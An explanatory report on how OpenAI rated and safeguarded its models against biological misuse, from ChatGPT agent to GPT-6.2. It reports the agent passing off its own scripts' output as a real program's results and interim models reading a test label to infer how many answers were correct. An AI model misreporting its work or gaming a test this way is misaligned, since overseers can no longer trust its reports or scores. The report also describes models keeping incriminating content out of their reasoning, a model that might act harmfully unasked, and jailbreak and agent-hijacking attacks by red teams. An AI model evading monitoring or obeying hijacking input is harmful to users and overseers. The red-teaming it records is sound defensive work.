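The UK institute got further, finding seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. It found them over four rounds of attacks and repairs that started with o3 and an older set of safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give the institute the updated system for more testing. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, credited the institute with making the product safer and reported that the patches came before release, which fits the system card's publication on launch day. But OpenAI reported no retest by the institute, so at launch the public had only the company's word that the patches worked.

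The institute had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute could use helpful-only models and prototype safeguards, and could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI also turned off account bans and some other protections for the tests. The seven attacks show that reusable attacks existed, which was the failure OpenAI most wanted to prevent, but they do not show how quickly an attacker without these advantages could have succeeded.

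This work began in May 2025, continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described OpenAI product configurations that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. Measuring a filter's accuracy cannot reveal such gaps, because the filter never receives the text.

In September, OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, developing a universal attack on the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is the best outside support for its argument that persistence exposes attackers. However, bans were switched off during the exercise, so it could not show whether a ban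 would have come in time. The testing period also ended with GPT-5, so the institute's view may describe better safeguards than ChatGPT agent had at launch.

OpenAI did not publish how long each attack took to find. If the seventh took far more work than the first, the easy attacks were probably running out, but if it took about the same effort, many more probably remained.

CAISI, which had early access to the agent, tested the released product in July for ordinary security flaws and found two that nobody had reported before. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but it then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and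 the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The immediate danger was to the agent's users, but OpenAI's biological threat model also lists agent hijacking and account takeover as ways around its safeguards. Someone using another person's account would be harder to identify and ban. CAISI also had early access to test the biological safeguards, but OpenAI published no separate findings from that work.

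### How reviewers judged the card

Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting without definitive evidence. Teran recommended the company's approach, including its detailed system card and outside red teaming, as a model for other developers, but thought the real test would come in use. Teran asked how well the filters would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how fast it could detect and stop an attacker.

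The UK institute's work partly answers the question about jailbreaks. OpenAI had published little about detection speed beyond its two-day enforcement trial. It had also not published the analysis behind the estimate that an attacker would need weeks or months, though Teran treated that estimate as a research finding.

Transformer gave OpenAI credit for its precautions but objected that the public was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies. A week earlier, OpenAI's rival xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information, and testers later found that it would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Other companies were releasing powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

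The card gives little detail on two subjects that matter for a High model, one of which is security. OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards "associated" with High capability, but did not say whether these included the framework's High standard for protecting the model from theft. The card's short account of security lists types of control but does not match them to the framework's requirements.

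The other is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer and users did not intend. The Preparedness Framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High in any category. In the public card, OpenAI described no such safeguards and no tests of whether the agent would deceive its users or evade oversight. The nearest evidence came from tests of accidental mistakes and from SecureBio's observation that the agent passed off the output of its own scripts as a real program's results. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report may have covered misalignment, but OpenAI published only a summary. It also did not say whether a precautionary High rating triggered the requirement.

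OpenAI has since published much more about misalignment. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported a suite of alignment tests and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions when customers used it with tools. The main reason was cybersecurity rather than biology. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and was concerned that the model might take harmful actions in that field without anyone asking it to.

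### The High rating after ChatGPT agent

OpenAI has continued to treat its leading models as High in biology and chemistry. It did so for GPT-5 in August 2025, again saying that it had no definitive evidence. It later treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life sciences model, as High. In September 2026 it gave the same rating to all three GPT-6 models, including Luna, the cheapest. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026, are also High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

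OpenAI's explanation became more specific with GPT-6 Astra. The company dropped the sentence about definitive evidence and said instead that the model had exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests and should "be precautionarily treated as High". It added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion, but elsewhere in the same card it stated without qualification that Astra reaches High.

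OpenAI also published the thresholds, which it had not done for ChatGPT agent:

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

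The last column gives an upper bound because OpenAI counts refusals as correct. It does so because a model trained to withhold dangerous answers would otherwise seem to know less than it does. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had refused or answered only in part. Without those 16, Astra would not have exceeded the threshold on this test, and would have exceeded two thresholds overall instead of three.

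OpenAI may retire the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures because it suspects models have reached the limit of what the tests can measure. That would leave virology as the only test on which Astra exceeds the threshold. The High rating therefore still depends heavily on judgement about what written test results imply for laboratory work.

ChatGPT agent's 2025 scores can be compared with two of these thresholds, and it would have missed both. It scored below 42% on published procedures and no higher than 80% on tacit knowledge. OpenAI has since changed how it scores the virology test, and it did not report a score for the agent on unpublished procedures. If OpenAI was using similar thresholds in July 2025, the agent's scores on published procedures and tacit knowledge were not a reason to rate it High. That would be consistent with OpenAI's description of the rating as a precaution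 based on gradual progress.

SecureBio's tests show that progress since then has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from 2026, set records on some of them. GPT-6 Astra then scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest SecureBio had recorded until then, but its 61.6% on World-Class Biology was below Sol's 67.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put the next model at about 61% on the virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. It again found lower scores in some other areas and no distinct step change in biological capability. All these scores exclude questions that the models refused to answer.

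### The distance to Critical

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology. It based this on four tests that stand in for the design of new threats, three of which used unpublished experimental data. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. It came closest when predicting whether variants of a gene-delivery virus would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529.

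Astra scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, compared with Sol's 0.30 and a threshold of 0.60. Its best version scored 0.45 on a test of how viruses interact with host cells, where the threshold was 0.75. The fourth test, in which lower scores are better, covered the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Astra's best score was 12.58, and the threshold was 9.40.

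It is hard to tell from these scores how close the model is to Critical. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also cover only biological design, one of several obstacles OpenAI identified. The others include original ideas, help with laboratory work, and automation. The design tests have also been unreliable. OpenAI retired an earlier one partly because some interim versions of the model had used a label in the test software to infer how many answers were correct.

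OpenAI has nevertheless begun preparing for models that cross the Critical threshold. It is developing four detailed scenarios and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to work out which obstacles to monitor. It is also considering more safeguards but has not said when it expects to need them.

OpenAI's newest tests cover more of the Critical definition. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for its life sciences model, includes the same four design tasks. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) added several exploratory tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that uses 21 results that were not yet public to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, which used harmless organisms, Sequitur Research measured how much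 of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. This is relevant to whether a model could make a threat without human intervention.

### Whether the safeguards improved

FAR.AI got past all the real-time safeguards on GPT-5 before OpenAI fixed the weakness. Safety training remained a weak safeguard for some time afterwards. OpenAI later assembled biological attacks designed to defeat its earlier models and ran them without its filters. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks seeking high-risk information, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. The comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage because OpenAI chose attacks that were likely to beat the older models. But half the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those.

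Outside tests of Astra were also encouraging. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also accepted slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. About one in six dangerous requests still got a substantive answer, although SecureBio had noted that such answers from the earlier model varied in risk.

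OpenAI has also reduced its dependence on the monitoring that worried FAR.AI. Starting with GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. This is useful because a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company now says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

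Testing before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra again showed the value of having several layers of safeguards. SecureBio tested an early version with the biological filters switched off and asked it for help evading the screening of DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards blocked every request, so ordinary users would not have received this help. But an attacker might get past the filters, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer, leaving the model's own refusals as the remaining barrier. SecureBio reported the problem four days after receiving access. OpenAI supplied an updated version, and SecureBio confirmed before the public release that this version refused every request without the filters.
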